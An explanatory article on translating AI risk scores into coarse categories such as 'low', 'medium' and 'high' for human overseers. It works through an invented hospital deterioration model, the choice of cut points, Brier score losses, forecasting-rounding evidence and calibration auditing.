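# Translating AI Judgments into Coarse Human Categories for Oversight

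## What does it mean to translate an AI judgment into a human category?

Many AI systems produce a detailed numerical judgment and pass it to people as one of a few labels. A hospital model may compute a patient's risk of getting worse to several decimal places, while the ward staff see only "low", "medium" or "high". Lenders and employers use similar scoring tools, and many courts sort defendants into risk tiers. Each label is a category, or bin, that covers many different model outputs. A cut point is the score at which one category ends and the next begins. The overseer is the person or body that must accept, reject or audit the AI judgment, and often sees only the category.

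Whether the category is enough depends on what the translation removed and how the overseer must use the result. A single case, followed from the medical record to the bedside, illustrates both.

### From a patient's record to the word "medium"

This example uses an invented patient and invented numbers, but real systems take each of these steps. The patient is 71 and is on a general ward two days after bowel surgery. Overnight her pulse has risen and a blood test has shown high lactate, a sign that her tissues may be short of oxygen. The hospital's model recalculates her risk of deteriorating within 24 hours.

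The model first turns her record into tokens, which are short codes for medical events in chronological order. *Foundation Model of Electronic Medical Records for Adaptive Risk Estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a research model of this type called ETHOS. It uses one to seven tokens per event and replaces each laboratory value with its decile, meaning the tenth of all patients' values in which it falls. If the ward's model does the same, the woman's lactate enters as "ninth decile", and some detail is lost before the network computes anything.

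The tokens then pass through the layers of a neural network. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) analyzes FlatASCEND, a small clinical model with 384 such numbers per token at each of ten points between input and output. Nobody can look up "infection" in the list because, according to *Glyph* (2026), a single number in models like these typically mixes several unrelated clinical concepts.

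The model's last layer computes a probability for every event that could come next in the record. The model draws one event, adds it to the record and repeats until it has written out one possible future. Suppose it simulates 100 futures for the woman. Her first serious event is a transfer to intensive care in 41 of them, a call to the rapid response team in 17, a cardiac arrest in 3 and death in 1. None of these events occurs in the other 38. These shares form an output distribution, which is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all its possible answers. The hospital counts all four events as deterioration and adds their shares: 0.41 + 0.17 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.62.

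Finally, the system converts the score into a category. The score falls between the hospital's cut points of 0.30 and 0.70, so the screen shows "medium". Under the ward's protocol, "medium" requires hourly observations and an urgent visit from a ward doctor, while "high" would require the critical care team. The nurse starts the hourly observations and calls the doctor.

The model's native representation is what it had before its judgment was translated into the word "medium". It exists at three levels: the exact score, the output distribution and the activations. Patients who match at one level can differ at another. A man in the next bay could also score 0.62, but with 5 futures that involve intensive care and 57 that involve a call to the rapid response team, and the ward might prepare for him quite differently. Two patients could even share a distribution that the model reached through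 signs of infection in one and signs of bleeding in the other, and that difference would exist only in the activations.

Detail can also be lost when a model's probability distribution is turned into a score. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (Solo, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rare events. Suppose a complication affects 1 patient in 10,000, and a particular patient has ten times that risk, or 1 in 1,000. If the score is the share of 100 simulated futures that contain the complication, this patient has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, chance of scoring zero, the same score an average patient would usually get. The model computes a small probability of the complication at every step of every future, but these probabilities are lost when only the outcomes are counted. One remedy the paper proposes is to simulate futures in which the complication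 can't occur, record the probability p that it would have had at each step, compute each future's risk as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and average the results. An overseer who asks for "the model's actual output" therefore has to specify which output they mean, such as the probabilities at each step or the final score.

### Where the cut points come from

The woman's label depends on the cut points as much as on the model. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* describes a commercial index that predicts death within a year. Its scores run from 0 to 100, with those up to 14 labeled low, 15 to 45 medium, and above 45 high. The vendor set the upper cut point so that a quarter of the "high" group would die within the year. "High risk" on this index therefore means about a one in four chance of death, while a patient on the invented ward with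 more than twice that chance of deteriorating is labeled "medium".

Stanford Hospital's deterioration index, described in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024), updates every 15 minutes from 31 measures. When a patient's score reaches 65 out of 100, the system alerts their nurse and physician. The hospital chose 65 because a validation study had found that it maximised precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of deteriorating patients who trigger an alert), at 20%.

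Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that a cut point should be based on medical consequences instead of a statistical optimum. If acting on a patient who would deteriorate brings benefit B, and acting on one who would not does harm H, then acting is worthwhile when the risk p satisfies p·B > (1 − p)·H, that is, when p/(1 − p) exceeds H/B. In their example, a model for ovarian tumours, a common cut point is 10%. At that value surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, which makes sense only if the benefit of a necessary operation is nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable cut point anywhere from 5% to 40%. By this standard, the vendor's rule and Stanford's both still lack an argument, because neither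 states how the harm of missing a patient compares with the harm of a false alarm.

### Coarsening and re-description

Turning 0.62 into "medium" is coarsening, which means replacing a detailed output with a category on the same dimension. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023), an economic analysis of how to do this well, represents such a scheme as a series of cut points 0 = s₀ < s₁ < … < s_N = 1, where the receiver learns only which interval contains the value. Coarsening preserves order between categories, so every "high" patient has a higher score than every "medium" one. The nurse cannot recover 0.62 from "medium" but knows that the score lies between 0.30 and 0.70.

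Re-description puts the judgment into a vocabulary the model does not use. Suppose the screen also shows "possible sepsis". The hospital never trained the model to recognise sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A developer noticed that a certain pattern of activations tends to occur in patients with infections and gave the pattern that name. The name does not come from dividing the risk scale into ranges, and it may misdescribe whatever the pattern tracks. That would be an error in translation, whereas software that files 0.62 under "medium" has translated correctly even if 0.62 is a bad estimate.

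Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, for example, trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of 384 activations as a mixture of 16 features chosen from 3,072. One feature responded most to high troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and also to high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement. They named it "Elevated troponin with leukocytosis", which is reasonable but leaves out the electrolytes. They also warn against treating single features as stable, because retraining from another random start mostly yields different ones. When the concepts of model and overseer differ so much that no exact translation exists, the problem is called ontology mismatch.

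Some schemes look like coarsening but are not quite that, because they put different measurements on one scale. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* describes a tool that showed emergency department clinicians a single risk level from 1 to 10 during the COVID-19 pandemic. Levels 1 to 6 reflected the estimated risk of needing inpatient care within 72 hours, and levels 8 to 10 reflected the estimated risk of needing critical care within 24 hours. A patient could be placed at level 7 based on either risk.

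### When is a score of 0.62 right?

Cen, Siderius and colleagues note in *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* that the outputs of many neural networks are called probabilities only because they fall between 0 and 1. They show that even a weather app's 20 percent chance of rain in Boston has at least five possible meanings, including that it will rain for a fifth of the day and that it is certain to rain over a fifth of the city.

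Calibration gives the number a meaning people can test. A model is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% turn out positive. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) distinguish this from a weaker property, in which the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate. A model can have the weaker property even if it overestimates risk for half the patients and underestimates it for the rest. They also describe a stronger property, in which predicted risk matches the event rate for every combination of patient characteristics, but they consider it utopian.

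Even good calibration describes groups rather than individuals. Suppose 62 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.62 deteriorate. The rate could still be 74 in 100 for the half aged over 70 and 50 in 100 for the younger half. The woman on the ward is over 70, so she belongs to both the older half and the whole group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) identifies this as the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, each of which suggests a different probability, and the rate in one group does not by itself fix the probability for one member.

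The Brier score grades stated probabilities against what happened. For n patients with stated risks pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 for deterioration, 0 for none), it is the average squared gap:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. If the woman deteriorates, the model's 0.62 adds (0.62 − 1)², about 0.14, to the sum; if she does not, it adds 0.62², about 0.38. Hoessly (2025) derives the expected score in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. When the true probability is q and the model states exactly q, the expected score is q(1 − q), or about 0.24 when q is 0.62. An error of ε in the stated probability adds ε² to this, so the expected score is lowest when the model states the true probability. Stating 0.72 when the true probability is 0.62 raises the expected score by only 0.01.

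The size of a Brier score also depends on the patients. On a ward where one patient in ten deteriorates, a model that assigns every patient a probability of 0.10 is calibrated and scores 0.09, although it does not distinguish between patients. A model that assigns everyone zero is clearly miscalibrated but scores only slightly worse, at 0.10. On a ward where half the patients deteriorate, a calibrated model that assigns everyone 0.50 scores 0.25. Comparisons therefore make sense only on the same patients, and a low score does not prove that a model is calibrated. A label such as "medium" has no Brier score until someone assigns it a probability.

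### Three tasks for an overseer

Three people on the invented ward use the AI's 0.62 in different ways. The nurse decides what should happen to the patient now. The doctor who comes to the bedside checks the AI's judgment and may conclude that the model is wrong about the patient. A safety officer audits the system over many cases, perhaps a year of alerts, to learn whether it still works and which patients it fails.

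*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes doing a task with an AI system from overseeing that system. It divides oversight into correcting single outputs in real time, monitoring the system as a whole (which may lead to retraining), and enforcing rules and contracts. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a nurse who acts on "medium" and also reports that the model keeps missing confused patients has filled two. The roles matter when choosing a format because a format that helps with one can hinder another.

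"Medium" may be all the nurse needs to choose among the protocol's three responses, since scores of 0.62 and 0.55 lead to the same one. But suppose the patient, who was chatting at supper, no longer knows where she is, and nobody has entered this in the record. The nurse now has private information, meaning relevant facts that the overseer has and the AI lacks. This is common. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that clinicians often recognise subtle signs of decline before early warning scores register them. New confusion might justify calling critical care at once if the score is just below the upper cut point but might not if it is 0.31, and the screen shows "medium" in both cases.

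A doctor can compare "medium" with their own impression of the patient and disagree with it, but examining one patient can't show whether 0.62 should have been 0.55. The reasons behind the score may help the doctor check it more than its second decimal does. But a fluent list of reasons can make a wrong score more persuasive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on an output.

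The safety officer needs exact scores and outcomes for many patients. If the hospital stores only categories, nobody can check whether patients scored at 0.62 deteriorate 62% of the time, and typical "medium" scores could drift from 0.35 to 0.65 without the change showing in the log. But the full file of scores would be useless to a nurse on the night shift. An audit also can't replace the bedside check because, as the same book points out, aggregate review detects harm to individuals late.

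### Why institutions use categories

Hospitals sorted patients into categories long before they used neural networks. Britain's National Health Service grades acute illness with a score that staff can add up by hand from six routine measurements, including pulse and breathing rate, plus two points if the patient is on extra oxygen. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the scheme, and its main attraction is that each category comes with an action. A total of 1 to 4 is low and calls for assessment by a registered nurse. A total of 5 or 6 is medium, and a ward doctor or acute team nurse must review the patient urgently. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment. An AI model's score of 0.62 has no action attached to it until someone sets a threshold.

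People can also agree on categories. Before the national score, hospitals used many different scores, and the report says staff who moved between them were "speaking at cross purposes". With a common scale, an ambulance crew can say "seven" on the telephone and the receiving hospital knows whom to send. Lyu and colleagues add a reason that applies well outside medicine: people at different levels of an organisation lack the time or the expertise to absorb each other's full detail. They also note a drawback of a common scale, which is that people who face different decisions would each be best served by different cut points.

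Finally, an institution can write a category into a rule, train staff in it and hold them to it. The Royal College of Physicians asks every acute hospital to define who responds at each level and how fast, and insists that hospitals that automate the score keep the alert thresholds unchanged. It also made two exceptions. A single extreme measurement triggers an urgent review, because a low total can hide it, and a clinician's concern overrides the score. New confusion counts as an extreme measurement, so the woman on the ward would get an urgent review whatever her total.

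## How much information does a coarser scale discard?

A ward that replaces a score of 0.62 with "medium" loses some accuracy. For calibrated scores, the loss depends on how much the scores vary within the category and what number people take the category to mean.

### The loss inside a category

Suppose a hospital reports one number, r, for every patient in a category. By Hoessly's result, this adds (p − r)² to the expected Brier score of a patient whose true risk is p, on top of the p(1 − p) that remains even with the exact risk. If m is the average risk in the category, this addition averages out over the category's patients to

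(variance of p inside the category) + (m − r)²

The best choice of r is therefore the category's average, which leaves only the within-bin variance. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) similarly proves that, among forecast sequences that give every case in a bin the same number, the one that uses the bin's observed average scores best. If "medium" contains two patients, with risks of 0.35 and 0.65, the best single number is 0.50. It differs from each patient's risk by 0.15, which raises the average Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225.

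*Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) calls this loss of information "grouping loss" and repeats Murphy and Winkler's 1977 warning that a category can have exactly the right event rate and still discard information. If the hospital says "medium" means 50%, and half of the "medium" patients deteriorate, the category passes a calibration check even though it mixes patients at 0.35 with patients at 0.65.

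The arithmetic is easiest for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. With exact scores, the expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Dividing the scale into k categories of equal width adds the variance within a category. Values spread evenly over a width w have a variance of w²/12, and each category has width 1/k, so coarsening adds 1/(12k²), an increase of 1/(2k²) relative to the original 1/6. Two categories make the Brier score 12.5% worse, three make it 5.6% worse and seven make it 1.0% worse. A single category, which gives no information about individual patients, makes it 50% worse.

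This calculation implies that a scale of "low", "medium" and "high" discards little information if scores are spread evenly and each category is reported with its average score. In practice, both conditions are rare.

### The number people read into a label

A patient with a true risk of 2% is rated "low" on a scale that divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal thirds. A reader who assumes the middle of that category will take the risk to be 16.7%. With the exact score, the expected Brier score is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.020. Using the midpoint adds (0.167 − 0.02)², or about 0.022, for a total of 0.041, more than twice as high. If "low" patients have an average risk of 3% and the hospital tells the reader this, using that average instead adds only 0.0001 for this patient. The hospital could therefore avoid nearly all of the added error without adding a category.

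*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the standard way to separate these costs. If category k holds a share wₖ of the cases, carries the number pₖ and has an observed event rate of qₖ, then

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ)

The sum of squared gaps, known as reliability, falls to zero once each category's number matches its observed rate. The remaining sum falls only if the categories better separate high-risk cases from low-risk ones. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster with five bins who states 30% for every event in the 20–40% bin. Checking whether about 30% of those events happened tests reliability, but good reliability does not show whether ten bins would have been better.

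So far we have assumed that the scores are calibrated. If the fine detail in a score is mostly noise, coarsening can make it more accurate. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) covers forecasts that vary within a bin, and adds terms for the variance of those forecasts (V) and their covariance with the outcomes (C). It follows that replacing the forecasts with their bin average changes the Brier score by 2C − V. For calibrated forecasts, C equals V, so the Brier score rises by V, which is the loss derived above. When C is less than half of V, the Brier score falls, which means the coarse version is more accurate.

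Suppose a model gives some patients 0.50 and an equal number 0.60, but their true risks are 0.54 and 0.56. Each exact score is wrong by 0.04, while a shared score of 0.55 is wrong by only 0.01. As a rule of thumb, exact scores are worth having only if a ten-point difference between scores inside a category corresponds to a difference of more than five points in the event rate. This is the best accuracy-based argument for coarse scales, but only data on a particular forecaster or model can show whether it applies.

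### Where the cut points fall

The number of categories matters less than people might expect, and the position of the cut points matters more. In 1957 the statistician David Cox studied how to group a variable's values while losing as little information as possible. Eubank (1982) notes in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* that Cox's loss is proportional to the variance within the groups. That variance is also what coarsening adds to the Brier score. The share of information kept is the variance of the group averages divided by the variance of the original values.

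Splitting a variable with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution at the middle gives two groups whose averages are 0.798 standard deviations below and above the mean. Two groups therefore keep about 64% of the variance (0.798 squared). Wu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal binning of continuous traits*, calculated the figures for more groups because dairy breeders score cattle for traits such as stature, often on a scale of 1 to 9. With well-placed cut points, three groups keep 81%, five keep 92%, seven keep 95.5% and nine keep 97.1%. They conclude that the breeders' nine-point scale is defensible.

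These percentages use a different denominator from the Brier figures above. Grouping evenly spread scores into three equal categories loses 11% of their variance but raises the Brier score by only 5.6%, because most of the Brier score comes from randomness in the outcomes, which no report can remove.

Three groups keep 81% of the variance only if the cut points lie 0.612 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which puts about 46% of cases in the middle group. Breeders use a rule of thumb that covers three standard deviations on each side. With three groups, that rule puts almost every animal in the middle and keeps 2.9% of the variance. According to Eubank, each of the best cut points lies halfway between the averages of the two groups it separates. With three groups, the middle and upper averages are 0 and 1.224, so the upper cut point is 0.612. Eubank also shows that with many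 well-placed groups, the loss shrinks with the square of their number, so doubling the number of groups cuts the loss to about a quarter.

Hospital scales can resemble the badly placed three-group scale. If most patients on a ward have risks below 0.05, cut points at 0.30 and 0.70 put nearly everyone in "low", and the label preserves little of the variation in their risks. The hospital might have good reason to accept this, because a cut point chosen for its medical consequences, as Van Calster and colleagues recommend, need not be the one that preserves the most variance.

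### Recovering the distribution of scores

Izumo (2025), in *Quantifying Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions*, proposes a different measure. It starts from someone who knows only how many cases fell into each category and who reconstructs the original scores by spreading each category's cases evenly over all the scores it covers. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution P and the reconstruction Q:

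D = Σ P(u) log [P(u)/Q(u)]

where u runs over the possible scores. Izumo proves that D is zero only if the original distribution was already uniform within each category, and calls this a highly exceptional case.

In Izumo's example, ten students score 5, 3, 3, 3, 10, 6, 2, 5, 4 and 0 on a ten-point test. With a pass mark of 5, six fail and four pass. The reconstruction gives each score from 0 to 4 a probability of 0.12 and each score from 5 to 10 about 0.067, although nobody scored 1, 7, 8 or 9. The loss is 0.521. A pass mark of 7 gives the smallest loss, 0.381, and only the student who scored 10 passes. Izumo warns against choosing the pass mark to minimize loss. If a score of 6 is enough to follow the next course, the teacher should set the pass mark at 6.

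D and the within-bin variance can give opposite results. When every score from 0 to 100 is equally common, D is zero even for a single category that covers the whole scale, because the reconstruction is perfect. Yet a nurse learns nothing about any one patient from that category, and it produced the 50% increase in the Brier score above. Conversely, if every "medium" patient has a score of exactly 0.62, the within-bin variance is zero and the category's average equals each patient's score, but D is large because the reconstruction spreads the scores from 0.30 to 0.70. Izumo's measure therefore suits a safety officer who has only category counts and wants to know how the scores were distributed, while the within-bin variance suits anyone who needs a probability for a particular patient.

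### When an overseer loses nothing

A less accurate probability does not always lead to a worse decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) examines when it can, and defines one source of information as more informative than another if every result attainable with the less informative source is also attainable with the more informative one. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds for all decision makers, however they value the outcomes, exactly when someone could produce the less informative signal by further processing the more informative one, for instance by adding noise or merging values. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* concludes that anyone who reasons perfectly about probabilities does at least as well with the more informative signal.

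Hospital software computes "medium" from 0.62, so the theorem applies directly. An ideal reasoner who has the score can always work out the category and act on it, so seeing only the category can never help. Real people, who do not use every signal perfectly, sometimes do gain from seeing only the category, as experiments described later show.

The theorem does not rank every pair of scales. A scale cut at 0.30 and 0.70 and a scale cut only at 0.50 each separate some patients that the other merges, so which is better depends on the decision.

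An ideal reasoner loses nothing from coarsening if every score in a category calls for the same action. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are only two possible states, such as deteriorating or remaining stable, a signal that is at least as useful as another for every two-action decision is at least as useful for all decisions. It is therefore enough to know the risk at which each overseer would start to act.

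Suppose the invented ward has 100 "medium" patients, with calibrated scores spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.70, of whom 50 will deteriorate. Two overseers see the label:

- A ward doctor decides whom to visit. A visit brings 7 units of benefit if the patient would have deteriorated and costs 3 units if not, so visits are worthwhile above a risk of 0.30. Every "medium" patient qualifies. The doctor visits all 100 and achieves 50 × 7 − 50 × 3 = 200 units, and would do exactly the same with the exact scores.
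- A critical care team decides whom to take over. This brings 5 units of benefit or costs 5, so it is worthwhile above 0.50. With exact scores the team takes the 50 patients above that point, of whom 30 would have deteriorated, and achieves 30 × 5 − 20 × 5 = 50 units. With only the label it can take everyone or no one, and either choice achieves zero.

Private information can change the score at which acting becomes worthwhile. Suppose the doctor learns that a patient's pulse was fast because she had just walked back from the bathroom, and that, among patients with the same score, this explanation is three times as common in those who stay stable as in those who deteriorate. Visiting her is now worthwhile only if her score is above about 0.56. That value lies inside "medium", so the doctor, who lost nothing before by seeing only the category, now needs the score.

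### What rounding did to 888,328 forecasts

The largest test of these ideas used human forecasters. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran geopolitical forecasting tournaments. A team called the Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers, who gave numerical probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions.

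Intelligence analysts usually express uncertainty in words, and many people who study foreign policy believe that finer distinctions would be arbitrary. To test this, Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its bin. Three bins stood for low, moderate and high confidence, so any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. Two bins stood for phrases such as "we judge", which imply little more than that a statement is probably true. For seven bins, they tried both equal widths and the official US ranges of 2015. They rounded forecasts that fell exactly on a cut point up or down at random. For each question, they calculated the percentage change that rounding caused in a group's Brier score. They analyzed questions rather than single forecasts because forecasts on the same question are not independent.

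The table gives the mean increase in the Brier score over all questions, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

| Forecasters | Mean Brier score, exact forecasts | 2 bins | 3 bins | 7 equal bins | 7 official bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
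| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Across all forecasters, the mean losses are roughly twice those calculated above for evenly spread scores. One likely reason is that 19% of forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%, as far as possible from the midpoint of their bin. The losses also depend on where the cut points are placed. Mellers's *Returns to Precision* lists the official ranges, which are narrow at the ends (1–5% and 95–99%) and wide in between (20–45%, for example). Superforecasters lost 6.1% with these ranges and 40.4% with the same number of equal bins.

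The 236% figure is a mean of percentage changes, which become very large when the original score is close to zero. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 16.7% raises the score to 0.028, an increase of nearly 7,000%. A few such questions can dominate the mean, so the median loss of 54.7%, which is still large, better describes what happened to superforecasters on a typical question.

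The midpoint convention also affects the results. Friedman and colleagues defend it by arguing that a reader who knows only the range has no reason to expect any other value. But rounding to midpoints combines the variance within each range with the error from using a midpoint that differs from the range's average, and the second part can be much larger for forecasts near zero. They therefore also tried rounding to the average of the forecasts that fell in each range, and report in a footnote, without figures, that their findings were robust. This supports the conclusion that coarsening loses accuracy, but it doesn't show that superforecasters would still lose 236% if readers knew each range's average.

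When Friedman and colleagues examined seven equal bins separately, rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every one, with mean losses from 1.8% in the middle bin to 85.8% in the outermost. For all forecasters together, rounding the most extreme forecasts worsened the mean Brier score by 3.4% but improved the median by 0.5%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, rounding those forecasts improved both the mean and the median. This fits the earlier result that coarsening helps when fine distinctions are mostly noise. Many ordinary forecasters seem to have been overconfident in this range.

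Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use, meaning the smallest number at which rounding no longer caused a statistically detectable loss at the median. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins. Education, numeracy and thinking style barely predicted the number after controlling for forecasting skill, while an hour of training in probability, which the project assigned at random, was associated with about 0.7 more bins. People who answered more questions also had more usable bins, but this may be partly because small losses are easier to detect in larger samples.

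The decomposition of the Brier score helps explain why loss grows with skill. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) − S, where ȳ is the overall event rate and S is the variance of the forecasts. Someone who always states the overall rate has an S of zero and loses nothing from coarsening. A more skilled forecaster has a larger S, so bins could discard more variance. Their Brier score is also lower, which makes any given loss larger in percentage terms. This is only a tendency, because, as Friedman and colleagues point out, someone could separate likely events from unlikely ones well without making useful distinctions within either group, and would then lose little. Now that AI systems lead forecasting contests, labels designed for human analysts would probably discard a larger share of the accuracy of the best AI forecasts than of most people's.

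### A simple rule that predicts well but ranks differently

A simplification can lose more than accuracy. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, studied models that lenders and payment companies might have to explain to a regulator. Each model is a single equation that raises each input to its own power, multiplies the results together, and converts the product into a probability of default or fraud. For one set of loans, the equation contained 42 inputs, too many for anyone to read easily.

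They simplified the equations in stages. Pruning removed the inputs with the smallest powers and left about six for the loan model. A "directional rule" then kept only whether each remaining input raises or lowers the risk. A scorecard turned every input into a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a payment is above the median, and gave points for each condition met. A tally only counted the conditions met.

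At each stage they measured predictive performance and fidelity on four datasets. They measured predictive performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a model ranks the true defaults or frauds near the top and falls to about the overall rate of defaults or frauds when it ranks at random. They measured fidelity by Kendall's τ, which compares the simplified ranking with the original model's and is 1 when the order is identical and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

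Turning inputs into yes-or-no conditions reduced performance the most. On the loan data, performance was 0.885 after pruning, 0.642 for the directional rule, 0.329 for the scorecard and 0.300 for the tally, while random ranking would score about 0.10. The scorecard splits every input in two, which keeps at most 64% of the variance of a normal variable. The cut points were fixed at the medians, so a scorecard with better ones might lose less. After the researchers recalibrated each version's scores, the probabilities from even the weakest versions closely matched observed frequencies. The loan tally had an average calibration error of 0.002, so a calibration check would not have revealed how much performance it had lost.

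The credit card default dataset shows why performance and fidelity need separate checks. The directional rule scored 0.381 and the full equation 0.380, so the rule predicted defaults just as well. Yet Kendall's τ between them was 0.744. If ties are rare, they put roughly one in eight pairs of customers in the opposite order. A lender who uses the rule itself to make decisions loses almost nothing on the performance score. But if the lender keeps using the full equation and shows the regulator the rule, the regulator sees a rule that ranks customers differently, and the reasons the regulator infers from it for rejecting a particular customer may not be the ones that counted.

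Lumadjeng and colleagues found that a lender can often estimate this disagreement before building the rule, using the fitted powers and the correlations among the inputs. On three of the datasets, their predictions of Kendall's τ were off by an average of 0.017. On the fourth, where the most important inputs were small whole numbers and many cases tied, the average error was 0.236. A lender with similar data would therefore have to compare the two rankings directly.

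## Are coarse categories easier to verify than exact scores?

Coarse categories discard information, but they may make a model easier to check. An auditor has to pool many patients to test a score, and a category already groups patients.

### Grouping cases to test calibration

Suppose the safety officer on the invented ward has 1,000 past cases, each with a score and an outcome. To test calibration, the officer sorts the cases into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its patients who deteriorated. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps over all cases:

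ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |s_b − o_b|

where bin b holds n_b of the n cases and has an average score of s_b and an observed rate of o_b.

With more bins, each holds fewer cases, so chance has a larger effect on its observed rate. The standard error of that rate is √(q(1 − q)/n_b), where q is the true rate and n_b is the number of cases in the bin. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with five bins of 200 cases each and 16 points with 100 bins of ten cases each. About a third of the ten-case bins would show a rate of 30% or lower, or 70% or higher, by chance. The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated model with risks near 50% would have an ECE of about 3 points with five bins and 12 points with 100.

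*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) analyzes a correction that meteorologists devised. It squares the gap between stated risk and observed rate in each bin, then subtracts o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1) as an estimate of what chance contributed, where o_b is the observed rate and n_b is the number of cases in the bin. If a bin of ten cases has a stated risk of 0.50 and an observed rate of 0.70, the squared gap is 0.040 and the correction is 0.023, which leaves 0.017. With the correction, the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to it. Going from five bins to 100 would then take about 4.5 times as many cases instead of 20. This helps only with the overall error, and an auditor who wants to know which bin is wrong still needs enough cases in that bin.

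### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Wide bins reduce the noise but can hide errors. Suppose half of the "medium" patients score 0.40 and half score 0.60, but 60% of the first group and 40% of the second deteriorate. The average score and the observed rate are both 50%, so the bin passes the check, although every score is 20 points off and the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only understate the calibration error of a continuous score. For any set of bins, they construct a population in which the binned error is zero although the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

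That is a worst case, so they also looked at a real image classifier. They recalibrated its confidence with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from raw scores to probabilities, then tested it on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice as high. Anyone relying on the 15-bin figure would seriously underestimate the error, though by far less than in the theoretical worst case.

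The problem disappears if the model can output only a few values. Suppose the hospital's software reports only 0.15, 0.50 or 0.85. Every case in a bin then has the same score, so errors in different scores can't cancel, and the officer's result differs from the true calibration error only because of sampling noise. This is the best argument for categories as an audit tool. Like the Brier score, the test requires each category to have a number. It also verifies only the values the nurse sees, so it doesn't cover the hidden score of 0.62 if the critical care team works from that.

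### Fitting a curve before binning

One simple way to give each category a number is histogram binning. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, it replaces every score in a bin with the rate observed there. This needs a lot of data, because with 1,000 cases and 100 bins, each replacement value rests on ten outcomes. Kumar and colleagues propose a method that needs less. It divides the past cases into three sets:

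1. On the first set, fit a smooth curve that turns raw scores into probabilities.
2. On the second, choose cut points that put equal numbers of cases in each bin.
3. On the third, average the curve's values in each bin, and report that average for every future case that falls there.

The curve's values in a bin might range from 0.48 to 0.53, while the outcomes are all 0 or 1, so an average of the curve's values is much steadier. To reduce the calibration error to ε with B output values, histogram binning needs on the order of B/ε² cases, and the combined method needs about B + 1/ε². For ten values and an error of 0.05, that is 4,000 cases versus 410, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a test with 1,000 labeled pictures and 100 bins for each class, the combined method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

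The guarantee depends on the curve. If no curve of the chosen shape fits the data well, the categories can inherit its error.

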